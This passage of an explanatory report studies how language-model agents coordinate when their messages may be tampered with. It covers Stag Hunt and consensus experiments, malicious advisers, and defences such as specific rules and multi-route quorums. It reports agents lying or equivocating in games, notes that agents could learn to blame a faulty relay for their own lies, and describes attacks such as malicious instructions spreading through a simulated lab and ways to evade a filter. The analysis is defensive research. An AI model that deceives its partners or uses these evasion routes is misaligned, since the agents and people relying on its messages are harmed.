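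Lying raises the chance that B receives a false report from 10% to 100%, and it gains A 0.9 points on average. To deter this, the punishment for a false report must take at least 1 point from A on average. B can do this by tossing a coin after each false report and suspending the sharing for a night if it lands heads. An honest A then loses 0.1 points a night for reports it never sent, and B loses the same. If B suspends the sharing after only a quarter of false reports, honest agents lose half as much, but A gains by lying every night.

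B can do better by judging a month at a time. Over 30 nights, an honest A will have about three false reports. Suppose B suspends the sharing only if there are eight or more, which happens to an honest A in 0.8% of months. A single lie raises the chance only to 2.2%, so the suspension must last about 33 nights to make even one lie a month unprofitable. But honest agents trigger it so rarely that they each lose only about half a point a month, compared with 3 points under the nightly rule.

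The monthly rule works only if A doesn't know the count. If A learns on the last night that B has recorded just two false reports, it can lie without risk. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, treat the delay in reporting the count as a separate design choice. With perfect monitoring, a shorter delay has the same effect as more patient players, but with imperfect monitoring the effects differ. A must also care enough about the following month for the threat of a long suspension to deter it.

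Even extremely patient players can't always sustain full cooperation. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) analyses a relationship in which one side has private information and the other counts its "aggressions", with a period of punishment if the count is suspiciously high. The best equilibrium falls short of full cooperation because the informed player has to shirk at times and then win back trust by waiting or by making gestures that lower its own payoff. If the information problem is bad enough, the players do best by giving up on cooperation altogether.

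Language-model agents also make errors of their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates that models in a repeated game departed from the simple rule they most resembled in 7% to 21% of rounds. Those errors were in choosing actions, and the rate for reports could differ. But if A misreported its load by accident on 20% of nights and the relay replaced another 10% of reports at random, B would receive an innocent false report on about 28% of nights. An honest A would have eight or more such reports in most months, so B would have to raise its limit.

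These calculations all assume that the relay interferes at random. Pooling the evidence protects honest agents from accidents, but it lets a deliberate attacker do much more damage. A tamperer that knows the monthly rule can alter exactly eight reports and trigger a 33-night suspension, in which each agent loses 66 points. Under the nightly rule, each agent would lose about 8 points from the same eight alterations.

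Of the theories above, only the one by Lipnowski and colleagues includes purposeful interference, and there the sender is the one who interferes. None covers an outsider that wants to stop the repair, or an intermediary with its own interests.

### What experiments have tested

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as the sender in the standard Crawford–Sobel example, with biases from 0 to 0.12. They collected 39,569 messages over a channel that nobody tampered with. They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the pooled results because it broke the required format too often.

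The other models typically reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a vague range. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Almost all of these reports were false if taken literally, but a receiver that knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true number. Counting false statements would therefore badly overstate how much these models deceived anyone. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

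When told how many ranges the theoretical equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the four older models almost never did. None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without this information. That may not show a preference for honesty, because the simulated receiver had already learned how to interpret each sender's messages, and with such a receiver full disclosure also gave the sender its best payoff. The researchers say their results don't show what the models would do when a vague message would earn the sender a higher payoff.

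The study also shows how an automated judge can go wrong. The first version of the software that interpreted the messages read "Interval 7" as the number 7. It therefore scored one model as revealing very little, even though 80% of that model's messages stated the exact equilibrium ranges. The researchers found the mistake by checking the original text.

Language models do lie in other games. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) finds signs that models misrepresent their planned actions even in a Stag Hunt, although the study assumes that the receiver believes everything. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a game about sustainability lied about their intentions but almost never backstabbed, which the study considers the worst kind of lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed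 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure. The agents equivocated more than they lied outright, especially under social pressure, and it rarely helped them win.

None of these experiments tests noisy talk, secretly replaced reports or blaming the channel. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) notes that research on language models has paid little attention to information design, the field of Lipnowski and colleagues' model. Experiments on repeated play tend to remove uncertainty about what the other player did. For example, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives each model the history of earlier moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a player can't blame a defection on the channel.

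It is still unknown whether possible tampering makes language-model agents lie more or less. An experiment to find out would need to keep the conflict between the agents fixed, vary the rate of tampering, and record both what A knew and what it sent. In some runs, A should also see how B reacted to earlier false messages, because A can learn to blame the relay only if it sees that B sometimes accepts the excuse.

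## Measuring the harm when agents' reports are altered

A hunt may fail because the agents stopped trusting one another and chose Hare, or because they all chose Stag and the alteration itself ruined the hunt. The failure alone doesn't show which happened. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by recording what each agent chose before a simulator changed it.

### A Stag Hunt with reversed choices

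Most groups in the study have two, three or five agents and play one, two or four rounds. All agents in a group run on the same model, and the study covers seven models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2. As before, a stag hunt succeeds only if at least M of the N agents join it. An agent earns 4 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for choosing Hare.

The agents report in a fixed order. Each reads all earlier reports, then gives its choice, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason. In the prompt, agents are asked to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether they trust the others' reports, but they aren't told how many agents are corrupted or which ones.

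The simulator picks the corrupted agents at random before the first round and keeps the same ones for the whole game. It saves each of their original choices for the analysis, then reverses the choice and adds a reason that fits the reversed one. It leaves the confidence score unchanged. An agent's only inputs are the prompt and the public record, so if A is corrupted and chooses Stag, in the next round it reads that it chose Hare.

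| Quantity | A's value | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | Stag | Whether A was willing to hunt |
| Public report | Hare | What later agents know about A |
| Executed action | Hare | Whether the hunt succeeds, and the payoffs |

Liu and colleagues calculate success twice, once from the original choices and once from the executed actions. They call the second figure *public success*, because in their game the executed action always matches the public report. They also record how often the uncorrupted agents, which they call honest, choose Stag.

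### How inversion defeats a willing group

The main setting has five agents, and three must hunt the stag to succeed. With one corrupted agent (20%), the success rate is 97% by both measures. With four (80%), it is 78% by original choices but 12% by executed actions. Someone who saw only the executed actions would think the agents had almost given up on cooperating.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose all five agents choose Stag in every round, whatever they read.

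| Corrupted agents | Share of the group | Agents that hunt the stag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | Success |
| 2 | 40% | 3 | Success |
| 3 | 60% | 2 | Failure |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | Failure |

If F of the N agents are corrupted, N − F still hunt the stag, and the hunt needs at least M. So the hunt can succeed only if the corrupted share is at most 1 − M/N, which is 40% here. Above that limit, a unanimous group fails every time, even though no agent has lost trust. If the hunt needed every agent, as the repair does, the limit would be zero.

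Above the limit, public success also no longer measures how willing the agents were to hunt. With four corrupted agents, three agents can end up hunting the stag only if at least two of the corrupted agents chose Hare. The 12% of successful hunts therefore all came from rounds in which some agents had not wanted to hunt.

The harm also depends on how the corrupted agents' actions are altered. If the simulator picked each corrupted agent's action at random instead of reversing it, a unanimous group with three corrupted agents would succeed 87.5% of the time instead of never. Liu and colleagues tried random alteration with three of the models, across a sample of settings. In the first round, public success was 82% with random alteration and 61% with reversal, but by the third round it was 71% with either method.

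The agents' choices did change, though, and the failure rate based on their original choices rose from about 3% to 22%. If all five agents chose independently and with the same probability, the share choosing Stag would have fallen from about 85% to 66%, a substantial decline but much smaller than the fall in public success.

Payoffs show a similar split. The table gives the honest agents' average payoff in the main setting.

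| Corrupted share | Actual payoff | Payoff from carrying out the original choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.70 | 3.22 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 3.03 | 1.59 |

The gap accounts for about two-thirds of the loss from the maximum of 4 at 60% corruption and slightly less at 80%. This split is rough because later agents would have read different reports, and might have chosen differently, if the simulator had carried out the original choices from the start.

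Both actual payoffs are also below 2, the payoff an agent can guarantee by always choosing Hare. The honest agents remained willing to hunt, which kept success measured by the original choices high but lost them points.

### Whether the agents followed the reports

Under these payoffs, Stag is worth choosing if there is at least a 50% chance that two or more of the other four agents will hunt the stag. If each does so independently with probability q, that chance is

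> 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³

If one agent hunts, the hunt has a one-half chance of success when each of the other four hunts with a probability q of about 0.39. This threshold is low because the hunt needs only three of the five agents. If it needed all five, q would have to be 0.84.

Liu and colleagues compared the honest agents' choices with three rules that estimate q from the public reports and recommend Stag if the estimate reaches the threshold. The simplest rule uses the share of Stag reports so far in the round. The second also uses information from earlier rounds, and the third gives more weight to agents whose past reports matched the outcome of the hunt.

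For example, suppose an agent has read one Stag report and two Hare reports. The simplest rule estimates q at 0.33 and recommends Hare. If the second rule ended the previous round with an estimate of 0.8, it averages this with a starting value of 0.5 to get 0.65. It then gives that average the weight of two reports, so its new estimate is (2 × 0.65 + 1)/5 = 0.46, and it recommends Stag.

Over 2,852 decisions, the agents' choices matched the simplest rule 83% of the time and each of the others 85%. These figures are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the choices matched a rule that always recommended Stag. If honest agents chose Stag on 80% of their turns, that rule would match 80% of their choices without using the reports.

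The agents' choices are better evidence that the reports mattered. For six of the seven models, agents generally became more likely to choose Stag as the estimate rose past the threshold. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear threshold and had a match rate of about 62% under every rule. Across all models, an agent that had read only Stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag than one that had read only Hare reports.

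However, these are correlations between choices that share a history. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that correlations can overstate the effect of communication and that changing the messages is a better test. In one of Liu and colleagues' own results, agents that had seen more corrupted reports were less likely to choose Stag, but this relationship reversed once the analysis accounted for how many reports said Stag.

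The rules also don't account for speaking order. Suppose the fourth speaker has read one Stag report and two Hare reports. Under the simplest rule, it should choose Hare, but Stag is better if neither of the last two speakers is corrupted. The fifth speaker would then read two Stag reports and could complete the hunt, earning 4 instead of 2. If the fourth speaker worked this out and chose Stag, its choice would count as a mismatch.

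The threshold helps explain why public success is a poor guide. Suppose everyone chooses Stag and an honest agent speaks last. With two corrupted agents, half of the reports it reads are Stag, which is above the threshold of 0.39. With three, only a quarter are, which is below it. An agent following the simplest rule would switch to Hare at the same level of corruption at which inverted reports alone make a unanimous group appear to fail. A sharp fall in public success at that point could come from agents switching to Hare or from the inversion itself.

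### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The main limitation is that the simulator changed actions as well as messages. The altered reports misrepresented the agents' choices but correctly predicted their actions, so an agent that believed the reports was not misled about the hunt.

*Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) distinguishes a *perception error*, where a player wrongly observes another's action, from an *implementation error*, where a player takes an action it didn't intend. Liu and colleagues' procedure creates implementation errors and reports them accurately. An intruder in the data centres' relay would instead create perception errors, because the threat model assumes it can't access the agents' machines.

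The two kinds of error lead to different outcomes in the repair. If the relay makes B believe that A will hold, A launches alone and gets 0. Under Liu and colleagues' procedure, A would hold too, and both would get 7.

Changing both an agent's action and its report calls for a different response than changing only the report. Suppose the four corrupted agents in a group of five choose Stag, but the honest agent, speaking last, reads four Hare reports. In Liu and colleagues' game, it should choose Hare, because the other four really will hunt hare. If the simulator had changed only the reports, all four would hunt the stag and the honest agent should join them.

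This affects how to judge the three decision rules, which ignore the corruption rate. Taking reports at face value is reasonable when the simulator also carries them out, but it could be badly wrong when only the messages are false. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes an agent that knows how often actions get flipped and uses that rate to infer what another player intended. Agents that knew the corruption rate could correct false reports in a similar way, as B could with the flipping channel. Liu and colleagues point out that simply discounting reversed reports may be wrong.

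The second limitation is that there was no matched group without corruption. The five-agent groups always had at least one corrupted agent, so the fall from 97% to 78% compares light with heavy corruption. Success measured by agents' original choices can't replace the missing baseline, because agents made many of those choices after reading altered reports. Some models also had trouble without tampering. In the available games with no corruption, GPT-5-mini averaged 3.64 out of 4 points and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.56, while the other five models earned all 4.

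Taking a baseline from another study would be risky. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* that letting four agents each send one word raised cooperation in a Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%. El Mir and colleagues used the same four models and payoffs, but with five rounds instead of three and a setting that made the models' answers less random. When nobody was lying, their agents chose Stag 89% of the time, and all four chose it in 77% of rounds.

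El Mir and colleagues did include a matched baseline, so the liar's effect on the honest agents' choices can be measured. A single lying agent reduced group success to zero, but this was inevitable because the hunt needed all four agents. In the first round, before anyone could see the lie, 98% of the honest agents' choices were Stag, the same as in the groups without a liar. In the second round, only 43% were Stag, compared with 91% in the groups without a liar.

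### Altering only the messages

To isolate the effect of false messages, an experimenter would alter the reports but carry out every agent's original choice. This is one of four possible combinations, since reports and choices can each be altered or left unaltered. Liu and colleagues leave the experiment to future work, and nobody appears to have published it as of early December 2026.

| | Carry out every choice | Reverse some choices |
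|---|---|---|
| **Report every choice correctly** | Untampered baseline | Agents that say one thing and do another |
| **Reverse some reports** | The missing experiment | Liu and colleagues' experiment |

In the missing experiment, a unanimous group would always succeed, no matter how many reports the simulator reversed. Any failures beyond the baseline would have to come from how the agents responded to what they read.

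*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) tested a language-model agent with messages from its teammates that were real, hidden or neutral, and carried out whatever action the agent chose. In tasks where the agent needed directions from a teammate, it finished safely 89% of the time with the correct message, 15% with no message, and in only one of 240 cases with wrong directions. This shows that a false message can do more harm than no message, but only one agent acted, so the agents did not need to coordinate.

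*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) used games between agents, including a Stag Hunt, and in some runs replaced the messages with random numbers without changing the actions. The effects depended on the model and the game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, cooperation between two cooperative Mistral Large agents was about 60% with random numbers, compared with at least 85% with any other kind of message or none. In repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to end up cooperating more with random numbers than with meaningful messages. These runs don't show how agents respond to lies about what another agent will do, because a random number contains no such claim.

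Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, came closer to altering a real message. They replayed decisions from four games, changing only the latest message. This isolates the message's immediate effect but leaves out its later effects. In a Stag Hunt, for example, one false Hare report might lead B to choose Hare, and C would then read a second Hare report that was true.

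The missing experiment should therefore start by copying the game after the first speaker has chosen. The experimenter can then give the second speaker the true report in one copy and the reversed report in the other, and let both games continue.

Two further controls would help:

- *Rewritten reasons.* The simulator should also write new reasons for some reports without changing the choice, because a new reason may be more or less persuasive than the original. Neutral text can have effects of its own. In Zhu's four-agent teams, the acting agent broke a rule in 5% of cases after a neutral message and 1% after none.
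- *Unaltered repeats.* Models can give different answers to the same prompt. Repeating identical prompts changed the chosen action in 14 of Zhu's 192 cases. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measures this variation by replaying each saved point in a game without any changes.

The experiment should cover every number of corrupted agents from zero to four, because the effect may not grow steadily. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) found that cooperation first fell and then recovered as messages became slower. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a fall in success from 97% to 78% takes about 45 groups per condition, and detecting a fall from 97% to 90% takes about 190. Several rounds played by the same group don't count as separate groups.

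The number of rounds also matters because agents can detect tampering from the outcome when the simulator changes only the messages. If three of five reports are "Hare" but the hunt succeeds, at least one report must have been false. In Liu and colleagues' game, the reports always agreed with the outcome, so the agents never had this evidence. A single round would show how agents respond before they can detect the tampering, and later rounds would show whether they learn to discount the reports. The experimenter should also record whether agents notice the tampering. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests agents on altered inputs, found that they often passed on unverified information without recognising the change.

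### Checking a claim that tampering caused a collapse

- **Original choices:** Did the researchers record what each agent chose before the alteration?
- **Actions:** Did the alteration change only the messages, or the executed actions too?
- **Arithmetic:** Would the group have failed even if every agent had kept choosing Stag?
- **Baseline:** Is there an untampered group with the same models, size, payoffs and number of rounds?
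- **Honest agents:** How far did their choices differ from that baseline, and did the models respond differently?
- **Information:** What did the agents know about the tampering? A warning can change their choices by itself.
- **Sample:** How many separate groups did the researchers test, and how much do results vary when nothing changes?

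## Choosing what to tell agents about the risk

The company that runs the two data centres knows that the relay may be compromised and has to decide how much to say about this in the agents' instructions. An agent that doesn't know about the risk may launch on a forged message, but one that does may also doubt genuine messages. Two 2026 studies suggest that such doubt can stop a group from coordinating even when nobody is attacking it.

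### A warning with no attacker present

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language-model agents to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposes a number and gives a public reason, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when about two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid only if every honest agent holds the same number and at least one of them started with it.

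In 600 runs with no bad agents, only 41.6% reached valid agreement. The rate was 15.8% for groups running on Qwen3-8B and 67.4% for those on the larger Qwen3-14B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

Some groups' instructions included a warning that the network "MAY contain Byzantine agents". For the larger model, valid agreement was 59.1% with this warning and 75.4% without it. The groups without it also finished in about half the time. With 25 runs per setting, single settings are too noisy to compare closely, but a 16-point gap across all three group sizes is probably not due to chance.

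However, the second set of instructions stated that there were no malicious agents in the network and added "trust them!" The 16-point difference is therefore between agents that were warned and agents that were promised safety, and a company with a suspect relay can't honestly make that promise. It's unclear whether agents told nothing about the risk would do as well as the reassured ones.

The warning also made the task harder. Reassured agents had to vote to stop once *all* agents proposed the same number. Warned agents had to vote to stop once all *honest* agents appeared to agree, without knowing which ones were honest. Suppose seven agents propose 20 and one proposes 31. A reassured agent knows that it should continue. A warned agent has to guess whether the agent proposing 31 is malicious, in which case the group should stop, or honest but slow, in which case stopping loses the game.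 Some of the warning's negative effect may come from this unclear stopping rule rather than from distrust.

### Running out of time

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents could propose any number and give false reasons, but they had to send everyone the same message and could not forge or drop other agents' messages. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. Most of the failures were losses of liveness, in which the group ran out of time, and few groups stopped on an invalid result.

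The harm from a stall depends on the job. In the repair, each agent loses only 2 points in a stall, while an agent that launches alone loses 9. Stalling would be the worse failure if the agents had to agree to shut down an overheating machine.

The voting rule also made stalling likely. The number of votes needed to stop depends on the size of the whole group, including the Byzantine agents. Their instructions described voting to continue as "usually best", and the table assumes that they always vote that way.

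| Byzantine agents beside eight honest ones | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, a single hesitant honest agent keeps the game going until the deadline. A lower threshold would end more games before the deadline, but some might end before the honest agents agreed.

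Berdoz and colleagues compared the two sets of instructions only in groups without Byzantine agents. They therefore measured how much a warning hurts a group with no attacker, but not how much it helps a group that has one.

### What unwarned agents do after a betrayal

El Mir and colleagues tested agents that had been given no warning in four-player Stag Hunts, 720 trials in all. A single liar cut the other agents' Stag choices from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, and the rate was 38% in the fifth and last round. With two liars, the rate fell from 100% to 23% by the second round.

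Giving up was the right response here because the liar never joined the hunt. The agents that kept hunting lost the most. El Mir and colleagues sort the models into two types by whether, in more than half of its trials, a model switched to Hare for good after the first betrayal.

- *Defection-prone* models did switch. In the main group these were Mixtral and DeepSeek, which averaged 2.42 points a round.
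- *Cooperation-persistent* models did not. These were Qwen and Llama, which averaged 0.45.

An agent that gets nothing in the first round and then takes the safe 3 points in each of the other four averages 2.4 points a round, so the defection-prone models did about as well as an agent could after trusting the liar once. A warning that made agents choose Hare from the start would have gained these models about 0.6 points a round and the persistent models about 2.5. In the games without a liar, where agents averaged 8 points by trusting one another, the same warning would have lost them about 5 points a round.

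The models that persisted had the evidence they needed. After four failed hunts, one Qwen agent noted that a player had kept choosing Hare. But it took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of "growing trust" and hunted the stag again.

A model's type can change with the size of its group. GPT-4o counted as defection-prone in groups of four, where it settled permanently on Hare in all 27 trials. In 12 of those, it had chosen Hare before anyone betrayed it. In groups of five and six, it settled permanently on Hare in only 10 of 27 trials and so counted as cooperation-persistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17 of 17 trials in a group of four and 8 of 14 in a group of six. Rates also vary within a type. Qwen settled on Hare in 2 of 15 trials in one group and 7 of 15 in another, both below the 50% cutoff. Designers should therefore test the group that will do the work, since a model's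 type in one group may not hold in another.

### A liar that sometimes keeps its word

El Mir and colleagues also tested a liar that chose Hare only half the time. Trust fell more slowly. The other agents chose Stag 97% of the time in the first round, 62% in the second and 48% by the fifth. All four agents chose Stag together in 12% of rounds.

This time, giving up was a mistake for the group. If the three honest agents had always hunted the stag, the hunt would have succeeded about half the time and they would have averaged 5 points a round. They averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have had by always choosing Hare.

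No single agent could have fixed this, though. The liar joins half the time, so each of the other two honest agents must join with a probability of at least 0.77 to reach the 30% threshold for choosing Stag. By the second round, they were already joining less often than that.

A tamperer that interferes on only some nights could do the same kind of damage in the data centres. The agents might also stop launching on nights without interference, and their own caution would then cause most of the missed repairs.

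### Telling agents what they cannot see

In another part of the study, nobody lied, but some agents could not see all the words. In the *ring*, each agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In the *star*, one agent at the hub saw everything and the others saw only the hub's word. El Mir and colleagues told some groups about these limits but did not tell others. The table shows how often all four agents chose Stag.

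| Layout | Limits announced | Limits not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every word | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the agents reasoned about hidden information, not because they lacked it. Their best evidence is the ring, where each agent missed one player's word, which did no harm as long as the agents didn't know they were missing it.

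But the two versions of the instructions differed in other ways. The unannounced version also left out the number of players. This seems to matter by itself, because when everyone could see every word, leaving out the number went with a rise from 77% in the ordinary game to 100%. An agent in the ring that doesn't know there are four players may think it has heard from everyone. The announced version told agents to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which invites doubt.

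The wording as a whole very probably matters. Going from full visibility to the ring caused a 65-point drop when the agents knew about the limit and no drop when they didn't. The study can't show how much of this difference came from the notice, the stated number of players or the question about safety. A cleaner test would state the number of players in both versions and leave out the question.

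The 100% is also not evidence that it is safe to say nothing about the risk, because the groups in the unannounced condition had no liar among them. In the star, most agents heard only from the hub. If the hub lied, an agent that believed it had heard from everyone would have little reason to check what the hub told it.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the models in El Mir and colleagues' study date from 2024, and Berdoz and colleagues used small Qwen3 models. The ring result did hold up in two further groups, one of which included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation in those groups stayed between 96% and 100% when the limits were unannounced. Nobody appears to have repeated either study on the strongest models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues used newer models but didn't compare groups with and without a warning.

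The closest evidence comes from a task in which one agent advises another. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or choose a safe repair for faulty code. A second model that knew the right answer gave it either honest or deliberately misleading advice.

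The models solved 71.2% of the tasks alone, 91.1% with honest advice and 30.6% with malicious advice. Robinson and colleagues then added a general warning that the advice could be "helpful or manipulative" and told the agent to follow only advice it believed was correct. With this warning, the success rate rose by 18.1 points when the advice was malicious and fell by 15.6 points when it was honest.

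The same study also tested a checking procedure in which a program makes three separate queries to the model. In the first, the model works out which action the adviser wants. In the second, it rates where that action would lead, without seeing the adviser's arguments. In the third, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The program keeps a running trust score for the adviser and follows the advice only when that score is higher than its estimate of the agent's own ability. The procedure raised the success rate by 36.4 points with malicious advice and lowered it by 17.2 points with honest advice.

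The procedure is strict, which helps explain the second figure. The trust score starts at 0.5. If the model rates the first piece of advice at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, the score rises only to 0.66. An agent that solves 70% of the tasks alone would still reject that advice if it conflicted with the agent's own choice.

Which approach is best depends on how often the advice is malicious. The table combines the average success rates for three possibilities.

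| Share of advice that is malicious | No warning | General warning | Checking procedure | Ignoring all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| 35% | 70% | 66% | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 61% | 62% | 70% | 71% |

On these averages, the general warning is never the best choice. Agents do best with no warning when less than about 32% of the advice is malicious, and by ignoring the adviser when more than about 39% is. Between those shares, the checking procedure does slightly better than either. For a designer who doesn't know the share, the checking procedure is the safest choice other than ignoring the adviser.

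The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the general warning, Qwen3.8-27B gained 35 points under malicious advice and lost 32 under honest advice, while Grok 4.5 gained nothing and lost 13. The study also had only 24 tasks.

The comparison with ignoring all advice doesn't apply to the repair. Robinson and colleagues' agents could solve most of the tasks alone, but B can't work out tonight's plan without hearing from A.

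### Rules that say when to stop

An agent given only a general warning knows to be careful but not how to tell whether a message has been tampered with. Several experiments have tested more specific guidance.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiations among five parties, one of which secretly wanted the talks to fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the other four could always pass one on their own. The same parties negotiated 20 times in a row, and after each negotiation they updated private scores of how much they trusted one another.

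The scores usually identified the blocker within a few negotiations, but by themselves they did not significantly raise the number of deals. In many failed negotiations, both the blocker and an honest party holding out for better terms rejected an acceptable offer. The honest party hardly ever noticed that the blocker's vote had made its own decisive.

Sarker and colleagues then told agents how to use the scores. Agents were to give less weight to claims from a party with a low score and count the votes they could realistically win. They were also told that if such a party kept blocking deals the rest could accept, waiting for it might be worse than settling without it. With these instructions, groups running on Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement 9 to 23 points more often than groups without scores. The improvement came from acting on the scores, not from more accurate scores. When the researchers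 reused scores from earlier runs and added only the instructions, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in one of the two settings. In the other, the gains were small and could have been chance.

The instructions made no clear difference for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which often ignored its scores when voting. The instructions also helped only when the scores carried real information. When the researchers fixed every score at 0.5 and kept the same instructions, agreement in three of four cases was about 5 points lower than in groups with no scores. Differences of that size are within the normal variation between runs, but there was no sign that talking about trust helps in general.

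A designer can also take the decision away from the agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) used a number game like that of Berdoz and colleagues, with 15 honest agents running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. All the honest agents were told that there might be Byzantine agents. In some runs, a program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest.

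| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs. In other batches, unfiltered groups with no Byzantine agents agreed 70% to 90% of the time, so the gain in the first row is uncertain. The gains under attack are much clearer, and they show that warned agents can avoid stalling if a fixed rule narrows what they have to judge.

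However, the Byzantine agents were easy opponents for the rule because they did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it cuts. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing numbers among the honest ones. The filter also needs values that can be ordered, so it would not help B decide between "go" and "hold" in a single message.

Examples may also work better than instructions. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents, in which a malicious instruction could spread from one compromised agent to the rest and cause an explosion. They compared giving the agents general safety instructions with planting in each agent a false memory of having handled such a message safely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that 76.7% of runs avoided an explosion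 with no defence, 83.3% when the agents remembered refusing the instruction, and 90.0% when they also remembered warning their colleagues. The agents accepted unusual but harmless requests about 87% of the time in all three cases. The general instructions gave a worse combination of safety and helpfulness.

None of these rules dealt with a tampered channel in a coordination game, so the evidence for specific rules is promising but indirect. The evidence against general warnings is only slightly more direct.

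### Writing the instructions for the repair

Suspicion helps when messages are false. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model agents were more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents, and performed better as a result. Whether to warn agents depends on how often someone tampers with messages and how much harm each kind of failure does.

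A rough calculation for the repair shows how to weigh them. In Berdoz and colleagues' study, warned groups reached agreement about 78% as often as reassured ones. Suppose a warning has the same effect on the data centres' agents, so that on a quiet night they both launch 78% of the time and otherwise both hold. Their average payoff on quiet nights falls from 9 to about 8.6. On a night with tampering, suppose that one unwarned agent always launches alone, for an average payoff of 4, while warned agents both hold and get 7. The warning lowers the average payoff by 0.4 points on a quiet night and raises it by 3 on a night with tampering, so it is worth giving if someone tampers on more than about one night in eight. If the warning prevents only half of the lone launches, that threshold rises to about 22% of nights.

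These thresholds come from a different task and a small model, so the company should use its own figures. They still show why a general warning is hard to justify when attacks are rare and do modest damage. If a lone launch could destroy the database, the same calculation would favour a warning even if tampering were very rare.

A warning may also affect what agents send, because it tells an agent with a reason to lie that it can blame the relay.

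The company doesn't have to choose between a vague warning and silence. It could give B an instruction like this:

> Launch only if A's message includes tonight's date and ticket number and arrives by ten to two. If it does not, ask the engineers to phone the other centre. If they have no answer by two o'clock, hold. Do not ask for any other confirmation.

From this, B knows what to check, when to stop checking and what to do if the check fails, and doesn't have to decide how trustworthy the relay is. The date and ticket number are a weak check, though, because an intruder can copy them. The company needs a stronger one if it considers such an intruder a real risk.

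Before relying on any wording, the company should test it on the agents it plans to use. It should compare at least three versions of the instructions: one that doesn't mention the risk, one with a general warning and one with the specific rule. It should run each version both with and without tampering, because the wording that looks best in one case may be the worst in the other. Average payoffs are a better measure than the success rate, which counts a harmless stall and a lone launch as the same failure. The test needs about 130 groups for each version to reliably detect a fall in agreement from 75% to 59%, the size of the gap that Berdoz and colleagues found.

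## Sending each message over several routes

Sending each message over several *routes*, paths from A to B that share no relay, is a stronger check than a date and ticket number. B compares the copies and accepts the message once a set number of them, the *quorum*, match. The agents don't need a shared secret, but the check fails if the tamperer controls too many of the routes.

### Outvoting a fixed set of bad relays

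Suppose the intruder controls at most t relays and keeps the same ones throughout. A sends its message over 2t + 1 routes, and B accepts whatever arrives on at least t + 1 of them. The intruder can produce at most t false copies, one fewer than B requires, while at least t + 1 true copies arrive. The earlier example with three relays is the case where t is 1.

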